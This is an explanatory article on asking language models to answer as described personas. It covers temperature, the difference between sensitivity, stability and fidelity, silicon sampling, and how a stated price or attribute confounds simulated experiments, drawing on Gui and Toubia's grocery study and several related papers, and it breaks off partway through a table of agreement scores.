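# Role-Play Prompts with Stated Personal Attributes: Testing Whether a Language Model's Answers Depend on Them

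## What it means to ask a model to answer as a described person

A persona prompt asks a language model to answer as a person with stated attributes. An attribute is a fact about that person or their circumstances, such as age, income or country (statisticians would call it a covariate). The outcome is the answer, choice or prediction the model returns. Researchers use persona prompts to imitate survey respondents, to guess how people would react to a message or a policy, and to find out whether a model treats some groups differently from others. The method is fast and cheap. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) spent $29 on the model's part of the first study in *Out of One, Many*, the paper that did most to start the practice. Knowing what the answers are evidence of is much harder, and depends on how the model gets from the description to an answer.

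### From a description to an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary simplified to four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and has the model compute the probabilities for the next token. Everything already in the text affects these probabilities. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this.

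A persona prompt such as "You are 71 years old" is extra text in front of the question that makes some answers more probable and others less. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and the program doesn't consult a record of any actual 71-year-old. Whatever link the model has between age and opinion comes from its training. Most of that training consists of predicting the next word in huge collections of text, which include what old people have written and what others have written about them. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well and on people's preferences between rival responses. All of these sources shape the persona's answers, and it is hard to tell from the outside which part came from which source.

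The answer is also a draw. The spread of the draws depends partly on a setting called temperature. The network gives each token *i* a score *u*ᵢ, and the program converts scores into probabilities by the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities in the example are the ones above. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who reads the draws as opinions. At a temperature of 0.1 a researcher would see "all" about 95 times in 100 and might take it for a consensus, although at the standard setting it is the choice of a minority.

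A run is one answer generated from one prompt under fixed settings. A single run shows almost nothing about how much the answers vary. Argyle and colleagues set the temperature at 0.7, but researchers cannot always choose it. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0 but could not set the temperature for GPT-5-mini, because OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models don't let users control it. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the Anthropic model of that name accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting at all.

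### An invented example

Here are two persona prompts that differ only in age. The prompts are invented, and so are all the figures that go with them.

> You are a woman of 24 and live in a small town. How worried are you about climate change? Choose one: not at all worried, not very worried, somewhat worried, very worried, extremely worried.

> You are a 71-year-old woman who lives in a small town. How worried are you about climate change? Choose one: not at all worried, not very worried, somewhat worried, very worried, extremely worried.

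Suppose a researcher runs each prompt 100 times. The 24-year-old persona answers "very worried" 58 times, "extremely" 20 times, "somewhat" 20 times and "not very" twice. The 71-year-old persona answers "somewhat" 49 times, "very" 34 times, "not very" 10 times, "extremely" 6 times and "not at all" once. With the options scored from 1 to 5, the averages are 3.96 and 3.34, a gap of 0.62.

So the stated age changed the answers. The 200 runs don't show whether 71-year-old women in small towns really worry less. The change may not even be due to age alone, since a model given a different age may also assume a different job, income or upbringing.

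Published prompts tend to be longer. Suchecki and Florès put the same question about climate change, taken from the European Social Survey, to personas built from 14,000 real respondents to that survey. Each persona has 31 attributes: a country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 statements about values. One example is a 47-year-old Polish woman in a town or small city, with 14 years of education, paid work and a household of three, who is "coping on present income" and for whom caring for nature is "like me". Each call gives the model one persona and one question, with no memory of earlier answers, and the model must answer with one of the listed options word for word. The 15 questions produced 210,000 answers per model, and getting them in the form of survey data was no longer a difficulty, since a simple matching program could read all but 18 of Gemini's and all but one of GPT-5-mini's.

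### Three places where an attribute can sit

In the invented example, the age belongs to the person the model plays, which is what most people mean by persona prompting. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts of 47 papers in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* and found three formats. Some prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"). Others set out an interview in which the persona has already stated her gender or race, and the model continues in her voice. The rest ask the model to think of such a woman and respond about her, which is not quite the same as playing her.

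An attribute can also belong to the user, as in "I am 71. Should I see a doctor about this cough?", which involves no role-play. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) study this case in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* and distinguish it from role-play, although the word "persona" is common in research on both. Their opening example is a question that a Gemma model, one of Google's open models, answers with "yes" when it has no information about the user, but with "no" under some ways of conveying the user's gender. The question comes from a set of medical questions for which doctors had checked that the right answer does not depend on who is asking.

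The attribute can also belong to a third person, neither the speaker nor the role, in a case the model has to judge. For example, a 71-year-old man claims on his insurance for storm damage, and the model must say whether the insurer should pay. Weeber and colleagues mention such decisions, including the approval of insurance claims, as another setting in which researchers insert demographic details into a template.

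The same shift in the answers means something different in each position. If the model plays a 71-year-old woman, the researcher hopes to see its answers shift with her age, provided that real people's answers differ in the same way. If she is the user and the medically correct advice is the same at every age, the shift is a fault. In the insurance case it looks like discrimination, unless age is relevant to the claim. There is also little reason to expect a model to behave the same way in all three positions. A model trained to give every user the same medical advice may still play old people as caricatures. Evidence that a model treats users even-handedly is therefore weak evidence about how it role-plays, and vice versa.

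### Sensitivity, stability and fidelity

Sensitivity is how much the answers change when a stated attribute changes. In the example, it is the gap of 0.62 between the two ages. Stability is how little the answers change when the researcher repeats the question with the same persona or alters something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Fidelity is how closely the answers match those of the real people described.

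These properties are easy to confuse. The usual mistake is to see that a model's answers changed with the stated age and conclude that they reflect how age affects people's opinions. The table gives average worry on the same five-point scale for three imaginary models, each with only one of the properties. The row for real women is also invented.

| | Age 24 | Age 71 | Age 24, options reversed | Age 71, options reversed |
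|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity alone | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Stability alone | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Fidelity alone | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Real women | 3.6 | 3.5 | | |

In the top row, changing the age moves the answer by about two points, but reversing the options makes the older woman the more worried one, and neither order gives answers that resemble the real women's. The model with stability alone gives nearly the highest answer for everybody, every time. The model in the third row matches the human averages when the options are in their first order. Its answers hardly change with age, which is correct because age hardly matters in this made-up population. But the match disappears when the order changes, so a researcher who had tried only the first order would have trusted the model because of a lucky match.

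Fidelity also depends on the spread of answers, which averages don't show. If a persona of a 71-year-old woman answered "somewhat worried" in half of its runs and "very worried" in the other half, its average would be 3.5, which is correct. But real 71-year-old women's answers would be spread over all five options, because people vary far more than their attributes predict. A persona that reproduced this spread would have to give different answers in different runs, so it would look unstable to anyone comparing one run with the next. A sensible test would therefore require the distribution of answers over many runs to be stable, while letting single answers differ.

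### What researchers use persona prompts for

The best-known use of these prompts is to simulate survey respondents, often called "silicon samples". Academics and market researchers test questionnaires on them or use them to estimate opinions, and Suchecki and Florès note that companies now sell them. The simulated answers need to match those of real people, and for most purposes they must also reproduce the spread of opinion and the differences between groups.

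A second group of studies predicts responses to a treatment. The researcher shows a message to some personas but not others, and takes the difference in their answers as an estimate of the treatment effect, the difference the message alone would cause. Errors in the level of the answers matter less here, because an error common to both groups cancels out. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, cites the most encouraging result of this kind, an adjusted correlation of 0.91 between effects simulated with GPT-4 and the actual effects in 70 pre-registered experiments. It cautions that this result concerns the size of average effects, not the accuracy of any individual's response.

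Simulated annotators label material that people judge differently, such as comments that may be toxic. The persona stands for a group whose judgement the researcher wants represented. There may be no single correct label, so the test is whether the persona's labels agree with the group's.

Bias audits instead use the method to study the model itself. The auditor changes one attribute, keeps the rest the same and measures how much the answer changes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a test of 37 models as survey respondents, recommends comparing that change with the difference between real groups, measured in the same units. In that study, the human data supported an effect of the respondents' role but not of their gender, so a model that reacted to both was right about role and wrong about gender. Measuring only the sensitivity and stability of the model's answers would not have shown which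 reaction was right.

### Where the practice came from

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) credits two papers with popularizing the practice, by Aher and colleagues and by Argyle and colleagues. Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They proposed that GPT-3 contained many biases, each resembling the outlook of some human group, and that a suitable description could select among them, whereas most discussion at the time treated bias as one defect of the whole model. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within human groups.

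"Out of One, Many" proposes four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. First, readers should be unable to tell generated answers from human ones. Second, they should be able to infer the persona's attributes from the answer. Third, the answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. Fourth, the relationships between attributes, attitudes and behaviour should match those in human data. The second criterion is close to sensitivity, and the fourth is fidelity in the full sense. None of the four requires stability, although an appendix reports results at other temperatures.

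Their procedure, "silicon sampling", deals with an obvious objection, that the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. If *V* is a vote and *B* a backstory, meaning a short first-person description, then

*P*(*V*) = Σ_B *P*(*V* | *B*) *P*(*B*).

GPT-3's mixture of backstories, *P*(*B*), is skewed. The researchers replaced it with the backstories of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and used the model only for *P*(*V* | *B*). This corrects the mixture but not any errors in *P*(*V* | *B*), so the method still depends on how accurately the model represents each kind of person.

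The early results on elections looked good. GPT-3's average predicted probability of a vote for Romney in 2012 was 0.391, compared with 0.404 in the survey. For Trump it was 0.432 compared with 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 compared with 0.412 in 2020, an election held after the model's training text ended. When the researchers rounded each prediction to one candidate, it agreed with the corresponding participant's reported vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases. Agreement was 97 percent among strong partisans, but only 59, 62 and 53 percent among pure independents in the three elections, not far above chance. The backstories included party and ideology, so much of the success probably came from linking Republicans with the Republican candidate. Independents are a harder test because the party label doesn't help predict their votes. Argyle and colleagues noted that political scientists also find this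 group hard to predict, and they expected silicon samples to match people only in the aggregate.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT adopt different personas and found that the answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the run. Newer models have not resolved these doubts about the method. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report from the Pew Research Center, concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers for each group.

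## Deciding whether the prompt asks for a correlation or an effect

When the invented prompts changed the woman's age from 24 to 71, the model could also have given her a different job, income and upbringing. Whether this spoils the comparison depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone estimating how worried 71-year-old women are wants a correlation, so those things should change, because they differ between young and old women in real life too. But to estimate the effect of a price rise or a leaflet, the researcher needs the same people in both conditions, with only the price or the leaflet changed. A short persona prompt can usually be read as asking for either the correlation or the effect.

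### Seeing a value and setting it

Statisticians write *P*(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of an outcome *Y* among cases where *X* has a certain value. They write *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) for its probability when somebody sets *X* to that value from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* entry illustrates the difference with a woman called Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on 20 percent of days. On those days she eats a banana with a probability of 0.9 and gets a migraine with a probability of 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas don't affect her migraines, but the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats one and 0.12 on days when she doesn't, because eating a banana is a sign of the deficiency. If she decides to eat one regardless of her condition, it is no longer a sign, and the probability of a migraine is 0.26, the same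 as if she had decided not to eat one.

More generally, let *u* stand for a possible background, meaning everything unstated that affects the outcome and that *X* itself doesn't change. Then

*P*(*Y* | *X*) = Σ_u *P*(*Y* | *X*, *u*) *P*(*u* | *X*)

*P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ_u *P*(*Y* | *X*, *u*) *P*(*u*).

The two lines differ only in the last term, because seeing *X* makes some backgrounds more probable and setting *X* doesn't. A background fact that influences both *X* and *Y*, like Cheryl's deficiency, is a confounder. Experimenters assign treatments at random because a coin toss carries no information about anybody's background.

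### Why a model fills in what goes with the stated fact

When a researcher states a price in a prompt, the model continues the text as texts mentioning such a price tend to continue, but she hasn't set the price of anything. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor that works back from the observed text to the states of the world most likely to have produced it. This inference can run backward in time. For example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. A prompt can therefore condition the model on an observation, but not directly on a fact about the world.

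A model with better knowledge still makes inferences. In another of their examples, a model reads that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. If it knows little about him, it may infer that he has gone home to his family. If it knows he grew up there, it might instead infer that there was an earthquake.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report, gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with probability 1, because the opened box always held the prize in its records. The correct probability is 1/2. The report is about a model misled by its own actions, whereas in a persona study the researcher supplies the value, but the source of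 the error is the same. Shops set prices based on their costs, customers and stock, so a price in ordinary text is evidence about all three. A price from a researcher's random number generator is not, but a bare prompt doesn't mention the generator.

Both accounts describe an ideal predictor. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how well theirs fits models that have had further training on human preferences. Practically every model researchers use for personas has had this training, so the question needed an experiment.

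### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, chose 40 grocery and household products sold by Walmart, including Coca-Cola, eggs, cat food and batteries. They tested each product at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price in steps of 20 percent. At each price, they collected 50 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 1.

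They first had the model fill in blanks. The prompt cast it as a grocery store customer, gave the current price and left a blank for the price at the customer's last purchase. Other prompts left blanks for the price of a competing brand and the number of days until the product expired. All three numbers rose with the stated price. Today's price can't change what a customer paid last month, and an experiment that changes one price leaves the competitor's price the same. Changing the price in the prompt therefore also changed the shop and the shopping history that the model's answers implied.

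Then they asked whether the customer would buy. For comparison, they put a similar question to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, excluding nine under rules fixed in advance. Each person answered for all 40 products at randomly chosen prices. Among the human respondents, demand fell as the price rose. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, with lower demand at very low and high prices than at middling ones. The shape remained when Gui and Toubia removed the price of zero, which would be unusual in a shop.

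An invented example shows how filling in could produce the rising part of such a curve. Half of the shops in a town are discount shops and half are delicatessens. In a discount shop, 40 percent of customers buy a bottle of juice at $3 and 10 percent at $6. In a delicatessen, 90 percent buy it at $3 and 60 percent at $6. Nine out of ten bottles priced at $3 are in discount shops, and nine out of ten priced at $6 are in delicatessens. In observed sales, 45 percent of customers buy at $3 and 55 percent at $6, so demand seems to rise with price. If an experimenter sets the price in every shop, demand falls from 65 percent at $3 to 35 percent at $6. A model that treats "$3" as a sign of a discount shop and "$6" as a sign of a delicatessen will reproduce the rise from 45 to 55 percent.

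The study shows that imagined facts change with the price and that the demand curve has an implausible shape. The first is a reasonable explanation of the second, but the study doesn't prove it. The procedures also differed, as Gui and Toubia acknowledge, because each person answered 40 questions in a row while the model got each one in a separate call. A person who had just seen free eggs and batteries at double the usual price had some reason to suspect that the prices were arbitrary, and the separate calls gave the model no such evidence.

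Not every simulated demand curve bends this way. *From Model Choice to Model Belief (2025)* reports one for Pampers, based on 1,000 runs at each price, that mostly falls, with small rises at prices of 35 and 40. In that study's prompt, the customer goes to the store to buy diapers, which settles one of the things a model might otherwise guess from the price. But a falling curve doesn't prove that the comparison is clean. In the juice example, if prices were less strongly sorted between shops, the curve would fall, but too gently.

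People fill in unstated facts as well. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether it was a democracy. They then asked about ten background features, wording the questions to refer to ten years earlier so that respondents wouldn't treat the features as results of democracy. In the simplest version of the story, beliefs about all ten differed between the two groups. Respondents thought the democracy richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. Gui and Toubia contrast human subjects, who exist before the experiment, with simulated ones, whom the prompt creates. This contrast is incomplete, because although the treatment can't change who a human respondent is, it can change their picture of the scenario, just as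 it can change a model's.

Changing the treatment in a prompt can also change a persona's unstated attributes. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave models personas with only an age and a sex, showed them one of two statements about immigration, and asked how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In separate branches of the conversation, they asked the same persona about its race, citizenship, party and ideology. A sentence about border security can't change a real person's race or citizenship, but the answers to such questions, taken together, differed substantially between the two statements in most of the six models when no further attributes were specified. Some of the questions are weaker evidence, because a leading statement might slightly change a real person's views on other policies. Still, the general result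 fits the grocery study, and it means that the two groups in a simulated experiment may contain different people. The measured effect then combines the true effect with the difference between those people, which can push the estimate up or down.

### Stating more attributes

An obvious remedy is to specify more details in the prompt, so that the model fills in fewer. This is similar to controlling for age or income when analyzing survey data. Gui and Toubia tried adding details in three ways.

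The researchers first had the model describe 500 customers for each product, giving their age, income, household size and other demographics, while the price was still blank. They then put each customer's description back into the prompt with a specific price. This brought the model's demand curve closer to the human one but did not make them match.

Next they stated a fixed price for the competitor, which for Coca-Cola was $8.26, the same as its regular price. The model could no longer guess the competitor's price from Coca-Cola's. But now all 500 customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it if it cost more, so demand became a step function. Real shoppers are often inattentive, have favourite brands and may not know what the other brand costs. Stating the competitor's price had made it the only thing that mattered. Psychologists call this excessive weight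 on whatever is in view focalism. Controlling for a fact in survey data can't affect people's choices, because they have already made them, but stating a fact in a prompt can affect what the model chooses.

The third attempt used a consumer panel whose members had answered the same pricing questions and taken a long list of psychological tests. Gui and Toubia described these people to the model in twelve stages, adding attributes each time. The error in the table is the average absolute difference between the model's and the panel's probability of buying, over all combinations of product and price.

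| Stage | Added to the persona | Attributes in total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demographics | 14 | 0.2250 |
| 2 | Tightwad or spendthrift | 15 | 0.0971 |
| 3 | Discount rate, present bias | 17 | 0.0989 |
| 4 | Risk aversion | 18 | 0.1413 |
| 5 | Loss aversion | 19 | 0.1478 |
| 6 | Financial literacy | 20 | 0.1524 |
| 7 | Numeracy | 21 | 0.1714 |
| 8 | Mental accounting | 22 | 0.1646 |
| 9 | Maximization | 23 | 0.1700 |
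| 10 | Minimalism | 24 | 0.1842 |
| 11 | Environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.2025 |
| 12 | Big Five personality traits | 30 | 0.1929 |

One attribute more than halved the error, and most of the later ones raised it. Gui and Toubia cautiously suggest that the model gave too much weight to traits that hardly affect a real decision about eggs. That is plausible after the Coca-Cola result, but the table doesn't show whether the number of attributes or their kind made the difference. The score that helped measures how hard a person finds it to spend money, which is close to what the model had to predict. It also came second in the only order they report. Had it come last, the errors might have stayed about the same for most of the list and then dropped suddenly. Even the full list of 30 attributes did better than demographics alone. It is safer to conclude that one relevant attribute can help more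 than a dozen others, and that a researcher can't assume the next one will help. Lin and colleagues likewise found that adding generic demographics sometimes increased the differences between conditions before more relevant attributes reduced them.

An added fact can also do harm for purely statistical reasons. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a scenario set in the Middle East. Democracy and a Muslim majority are negatively correlated there, and more strongly than in the world as a whole, so a reader who knows the location infers more about religion from the word "democracy" than a reader who doesn't.

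### A prompt that fits two questions

Gui and Toubia attribute the problem to the prompt. They call a way of prompting ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. "The product is priced at $6; do you buy it?" could be read as a question about what customers do when a shop happens to charge $6, or about what they would do if an experimenter set the price to $6. In the juice example, the first answer is 55 percent and the second is 35 percent.

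No model can get both questions right. To prove this, let *s* be the rule that turns questions into prompts and *f* the model. Suppose that *s*(*q*₁) = *s*(*q*₂) = *p*, while the correct answers *a*₁ and *a*₂ differ. The model returns *f*(*p*) in both cases, and *f*(*p*) can't equal both *a*₁ and *a*₂, so at least one answer is wrong. Repeating the run doesn't help, because *f*(*p*) can also stand for the whole distribution of answers over many runs. A better model doesn't help either, since the proof holds for any *f*.

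The proof doesn't determine which of the two questions a given model will answer. A model that always assumed that an experimenter had set the stated price would answer every experimental question correctly and fail only on the observational ones, which the experimenter never asked. The claim that current models lean towards the observational question is empirical and rests on the filled-in blanks and the odd demand curve. The proof does show that a more capable model wouldn't settle the matter, because the prompt doesn't contain the information that separates the two questions.

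Longer prompts can make the ambiguity worse. Gui and Toubia imagine a customer who has read an article on sugar and health and now sees a pack of Coke with its sugar content, a price of $4.99 and a soda tax. This prompt could describe an experiment on the price, the article or the sugar label, and each experiment would hold different things fixed.

### Telling the model about the experiment

The prompt can state how the price was set, if that is the missing information. Researchers normally keep human subjects blind to an experiment's design so that they don't give the answers they think the researcher wants, and have done the same in most simulations. Gui and Toubia instead disclosed the design to the model. They had begun their blinded prompt by telling the model that it was a customer. In the unblinded prompt, they told it that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour, that the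 price had been drawn uniformly at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomization.

On GPT-4o-mini this reduced the average error from 0.532 to 0.397. The error also fell on every other OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including reasoning models, by anything from 1 percent to more than 60 percent. Guessing a probability of one half for every product and price would give an average error of at most 0.5, so the blinded prompt did worse than guessing with no knowledge. The unblinded prompt's 0.397 is also well above the 0.225 in the first row of the table of stages, where the personas had demographics and the prompt was still blinded. The two figures come from different human samples, so we can't use them to rank the two remedies, but they give no reason to prefer unblinding to a well-chosen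 attribute.

The new prompt changed three things at once, so it is also unclear which of them lowered the error. The model learned about the randomization, and its role changed from customer to expert predictor. Predicting other people's behaviour is a different task from deciding what to buy, and an expert might be more accurate even without being told about the experiment. The prompt also stated the price range, which ran from zero to twice the regular price, so the model could identify the regular price as the midpoint. A customer who knows that $6 is double the usual price has a simple reason to refuse, whatever she believes about experiments.

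Testing the customer and expert roles, each with and without the description of the randomization, would separate the first two changes. Adding the price range to the plain customer prompt would test the third. There is a reason to change the role, since a customer who knows about the randomization knows something the human respondents weren't told. The drawback is that the model then forecasts a customer's answer instead of answering as one. If a forecaster thinks 60 percent of customers would buy and must name a single choice, the best guess is "purchase" every time, so the answers no longer vary.

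Dafoe and colleagues offer a way to mention chance without changing the role, which is to make it part of the story. In their nuclear scenario, an officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president and the democracy survive. The outcome depends on a few centimetres in the bullet's path, so it reveals little about the country's wealth or religion. Of the designs they compared, this one left the smallest differences in what people believed about the background. For a grocery persona, the story might be that a fault in the shop's computer has assigned today's prices at random. Differences can remain even when the story includes chance. In a study of subsidized childcare by Dafoe and colleagues, a lottery assigned the places, but respondents who had won still pictured a somewhat different employer from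 those who had lost. The scenario hadn't given the odds, so a winner could reasonably infer that the firm offered many places. A story also restricts the answer to situations like the one in it, and a fragile democracy where an officer shoots at the president isn't typical of democracies.

### Does unblinding still help after fine-tuning?

Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, or trained it further, on the human survey answers. They divided the products into four groups, trained on three and tested on the fourth, so the model was never tested on a kind of product it had trained on. In a second round they added 10,000 records of Amazon purchases, which are misleading for this purpose because they include no decisions against buying.

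| Training | Error with blinded test prompt | Error with unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blinded | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Most of the reduction in error came from real data. Training on the survey cut the error by three quarters, to 0.134, without any unblinding, and unblinding both the training and the test then lowered it to 0.113. Unblinding helped much more when the Amazon records were present, because they nearly doubled the error of the fully blinded model but hardly affected the fully unblinded one.

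Gui and Toubia's explanation is that a model can weight each source correctly when the prompt identifies which data came from an experiment. A simpler possibility is that any consistent label, even one with no causal content, might have kept the sources apart. The Amazon records carried the customer prompt, so in the unblinded training the survey answers and the Amazon purchases had different labels. Training with an arbitrary code word in front of the survey answers would show how much of the benefit depends on the model using information about randomization. The distinction may not matter to someone who only wants good predictions from mixed data.

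### Drawing the background before the treatment

A different approach is to control the order in which the model receives information. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The researcher draws the graph, and the model supplies the probabilities. The model generates the variables one at a time, causes before effects. For each variable, it receives only the text of that variable's direct causes and must produce a value from a fixed list.

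In their toy example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses the weather, then whether a person goes to the gym or runs outside, then whether the person's marathon time improves. In one graph, the weather influences both the exercise and the marathon time, so it is a confounder. The model's input for choosing the exercise includes the weather and the person's name. Its input for choosing the marathon time includes the weather and a friend's name, but not the exercise. To simulate an intervention, the researcher overwrites the choice of exercise and leaves the weather unchanged. In a second graph, the arrows are reversed, so the weather depends on the exercise and the marathon time. Real weather doesn't depend on either, but the 1,000 observations from each graph still had the statistical pattern that the graph implies. The structure came from the researcher's diagram, regardless of what GPT-2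 had learned about the weather.

To apply the method to groceries, the researcher would have the model draw the type of shop, the rival price and the customer's last purchase before any price for the product appears. The researcher would then set the price and ask for the decision, keeping the shop and customer the same at all 11 prices. Gui and Toubia's first repair did part of this, since the model wrote the demographics while the price was blank.

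Bynum and Cho designed the method mainly to produce test data for statistical techniques, and it doesn't solve every problem of a persona study. It protects only the variables in the graph, so at the last step the model can still infer anything left out, such as the expiry date, from the price. The final prompt has to include all the drawn facts, and the model may give them too much attention, as it did with the rival price for Coca-Cola. Drawing many different rival prices would smooth the step in the average curve, but as Gui and Toubia point out, the curve would then no longer describe any particular shop. One model also still supplies all the probabilities, so its quirks may link variables that have no arrow between them.

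### Checking a prompt

No single wording is safe for every study, but a researcher can find out fairly cheaply whether a particular prompt has this problem.

1. Write the question down twice, once as "what do people with this value do?" and once as "what would the same people do if someone changed the value?" If the first is the real question, the model should fill in whatever goes with the value, and the remaining steps don't apply. If it is the second, say who or what changes the value. For attributes such as race or age this is hard, because no lottery hands them out, and the researcher has to decide which other facts count as part of the attribute.

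2. List the facts that usually go with the treatment, that matter for the outcome, and that the treatment couldn't alter. For a price these include the last price paid and the rival price. For a political message they include the persona's race and where it grew up.

3. Ask the model to fill in these facts under each version of the treatment. Put each question in a separate branch, as Lin and colleagues did, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. They measure the difference between two sets of answers by adding up the absolute differences in the share of each answer and halving the sum. The result runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap, and chance alone keeps it above 0. For a yes-or-no question that splits evenly, two batches of 50 runs from the very same prompt will differ by about 0.08 on average. It is therefore worth running one version twice to see how large the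 difference is when nothing has changed.

4. If the facts shift, state the one most relevant to the outcome, or say within the story how the value came about, and repeat the third step. Lin and colleagues let the model supply the missing fact under both versions of the treatment, pick one of these answers at random, and give it to the persona in both. They add a few facts at a time and stop when the difference is small enough.

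5. Include a choice that the treatment shouldn't affect, because a model may describe a persona correctly and still choose otherwise. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a persona's appetite for risk and found that its choice between a bright and a dull phone case changed too. Stating a definite taste in colours almost stopped this. Stating that the persona had no preference did not: across test scenarios covering this and a similar pair of attributes, the irrelevant choice still shifted in 38 to 76 percent of cases, depending on the model. In simulated investment decisions, coloured labels on the brochures moved the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points, although the models correctly reported that the persona had no favourite colour.

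6. When comparing two prompts, change one thing at a time. If the new version describes the experiment, keep the old role, or test the new role separately.

Passing these checks makes it more likely that the simulated groups contain the same people. Real experiments are still needed to test whether the predicted effect is right. Realistic-looking answers are poor evidence that it is. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak correlation between how realistic the answers were and how accurate the predicted effects were.

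## Choosing the attributes, their wording and the answer format

Researchers studying the same question can choose different attributes, wording and ways of measuring the answers. They might give only the 71-year-old woman's age and sex, or add her income, religion and political party. The prompt might say "You are" or "Think of". Researchers might count the answers from 100 runs or read the probabilities directly from the model. Each of these choices can change the result, and researchers often make them by habit.

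### How many attributes

Gui and Toubia added attributes in twelve stages, and most of the later additions raised the error, but they tried only one order. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tried every combination of their attributes.

The study used five collections of texts labelled by people whose attributes were recorded. The task was to rate a text's toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, or to name the emotion in it. Each collection covered five to nine attributes. The toxicity data had eight: age, education, gender, parenthood, LGBTQ status, politics, race and the importance of religion to the rater. These give 255 combinations of one or more attributes. Five small open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, predicted how a person with the given attributes would label each text. The results are averages over three wordings of the prompt.

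For the four tasks with a rating scale, the measure of agreement was quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the average squared distance between the model's rating and the person's rating of the same text. *D*ₑ is the average squared distance over all pairs of one rating by the model and one by the person, whether or not they concern the same text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person rates four comments 1, 1, 3 and 5, and the model rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then *D*ₒ is 0.5, *D*ₑ is 4 and kappa is 0.875. A model that answered 1 every time would match the person on two of the four comments, but both averages would be 5 and its kappa would be 0. Kappa is therefore useful for the toxicity data, where 52 percent of the ratings are "not at all toxic" and a model could be right 52 percent of the time by always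 giving that answer.

The table shows kappa for the task on which attributes helped most and for one on which they mostly hurt.

| Task and model | No attributes | Best combination, if better | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| Toxicity, Llama | 0.275 | 0.299 (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Toxicity, Gemma | 0.230 | 0.271 (religion) | 0.231 |
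| Toxicity, Qwen | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, religion) | 0.240 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek | 0.100 | none | 0.072 |
| Politeness, Mistral | 0.448 | none | 0.365 |
| Politeness, Qwen | 0.435 | none | 0.375 |
| Politeness, Gemma | 0.372 | 0.411 (occupation) | 0.393 |
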